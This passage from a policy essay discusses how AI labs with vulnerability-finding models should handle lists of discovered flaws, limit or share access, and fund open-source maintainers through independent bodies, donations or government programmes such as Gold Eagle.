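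Deleting the list wouldn't remove the flaws, and anyone with a similar model could produce much of it again. The list is therefore most dangerous while the lab's model is well ahead of everyone else's. During that period, the lab should let very few employees see it and keep the details of different projects separate. The lab could also set a deadline of, say, 60 days for checking each serious candidate, after which it would offer the finding to the maintainer unchecked or pass it to an outside team. Without a deadline, the lab's queue can leave users exposed for longer than a slow maintainer would.

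### Who gets access

A lab that restricts its best model also decides who can defend themselves with it. By June, Anthropic had given or promised Mythos Preview to about 200 organisations. It chose mainly those whose failure could hurt many people, and estimated that for most of the new ones, an attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

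Some gatekeeping is necessary because the same model can write exploits, but that doesn't mean the company selling the model should control access. Anthropic has since widened access. Business customers can get scans and suggested patches from Mythos 5 but can't give it other instructions, and in October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals who pass its checks. These changes help, but a company with a security department will still qualify more easily than the maintainer of libpicture.

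Projects may also come to depend on one supplier. A monthly code scan that uses 400 million input tokens and 40 million output tokens would cost a project $15,000 a month at the price of Mythos Preview once its free credits ran out. A project could also lose access to the model. In June, US export controls led Anthropic to disable customers' access to its new model, Claude Fable 5, soon after its release. Access returned in July, but a project could easily have needed it in between.

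The patches and tests a model produces remain useful after the subsidy ends, and several companies now offer similar help. A project can protect itself by keeping its instructions and security documents in a form that works with any model. The Apache Software Foundation says its role is to let projects thrive without depending on any single vendor, and it accepted Anthropic's donation the same day Anthropic announced Glasswing. A cash donation fits that aim better than credits, because the foundation can spend cash on a competitor's model.

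### Alternatives to work run by the labs

Labs can pay for the work without running it. The main alternatives differ in who makes the decisions and who supplies the labour.

| Approach | Who chooses what to check | Who does most of the repair work | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab runs the scans | The lab | Maintainers, sometimes with the lab's engineers | The lab, plus maintainers' unpaid time |
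| Maintainers get the models | Maintainers | Maintainers | The lab for the model, maintainers in time |
| Projects get paid staff | The project | Paid maintainers and engineers | Labs and other donors |
| An independent body runs the effort | The body and the projects | Its staff, with maintainers | Its members and donors |
| A government runs or funds it | Officials or the non-profits they fund | Non-profits, with maintainers | Taxpayers, with help from labs |

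Giving maintainers the models lets them set their own priorities and costs labs little. This suits a large foundation such as Apache, which has people to handle the results. Labs need to pay the maintainers of small projects before or when they give them the models. GitHub's *Securing the supply chain at scale* describes a fund that pays maintainers to attend a three-week security course, which 125 people took in its first two sessions. The course teaches lasting skills, but three weeks of pay won't cover the time it takes to handle a year of reports.

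Paid staff can also do work that a bug search doesn't cover. The Atlantic Council expects that efforts to find and disclose flaws will fail if they ignore a project's health. It points to malicious packages that spread by taking over maintainers' accounts, as the Shai-Hulud attack did in September 2025. An engineer could help libpicture's maintainer secure the account that publishes new versions, which matters as much as fixing the overflow.

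An independent body could serve several labs, compare their findings, remove duplicates and use whichever model worked best. It would also have no product to advertise. Anthropic suggested in April that such a body might be the ideal place for this work in the medium term. Akrites, the Linux Foundation's shared response team, is the closest example so far, but labs are among its founding members, so its independence will depend on how much say they have.

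Having too many such bodies is also a risk. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) lists five industry efforts announced within about two months of one another, two of them by companies that sell repaired software. OpenSSL's security inbox had already gone from about nine messages a month to roughly 70. If each coalition scans OpenSSL and writes to it separately, the maintainers will be worse off.

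A government, unlike a foundation, can make everyone contribute. In July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to collect reports of flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure and coordinate their repair. It relies on the government's existing resources. Brundage wants far more: $1.4 billion over three years for open-source security, $1 billion for tools that help hospitals and similar organisations, and at least $1 billion a year in free or cheap AI from the labs for five years. Each year, the labs' contribution alone would be more than seven times Anthropic's $135 million.

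Governments can fund the wrong thing too. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for GNOME's bug bounty, which brought in more reports than GNOME's maintainers could handle. A government that collects reports of unfixed flaws may also want to use some of those flaws for spying, so a maintainer in another country may reasonably refuse to report any to the US government.

For libpicture, a sensible division would be for the lab to run its best model and pay an independent body in cash. The body would send an engineer to check the findings, and would offer to pay the maintainer for the time spent reviewing fixes. If the maintainer wanted to keep libpicture as a hobby, the same money could pay a second maintainer whom the first trusts.
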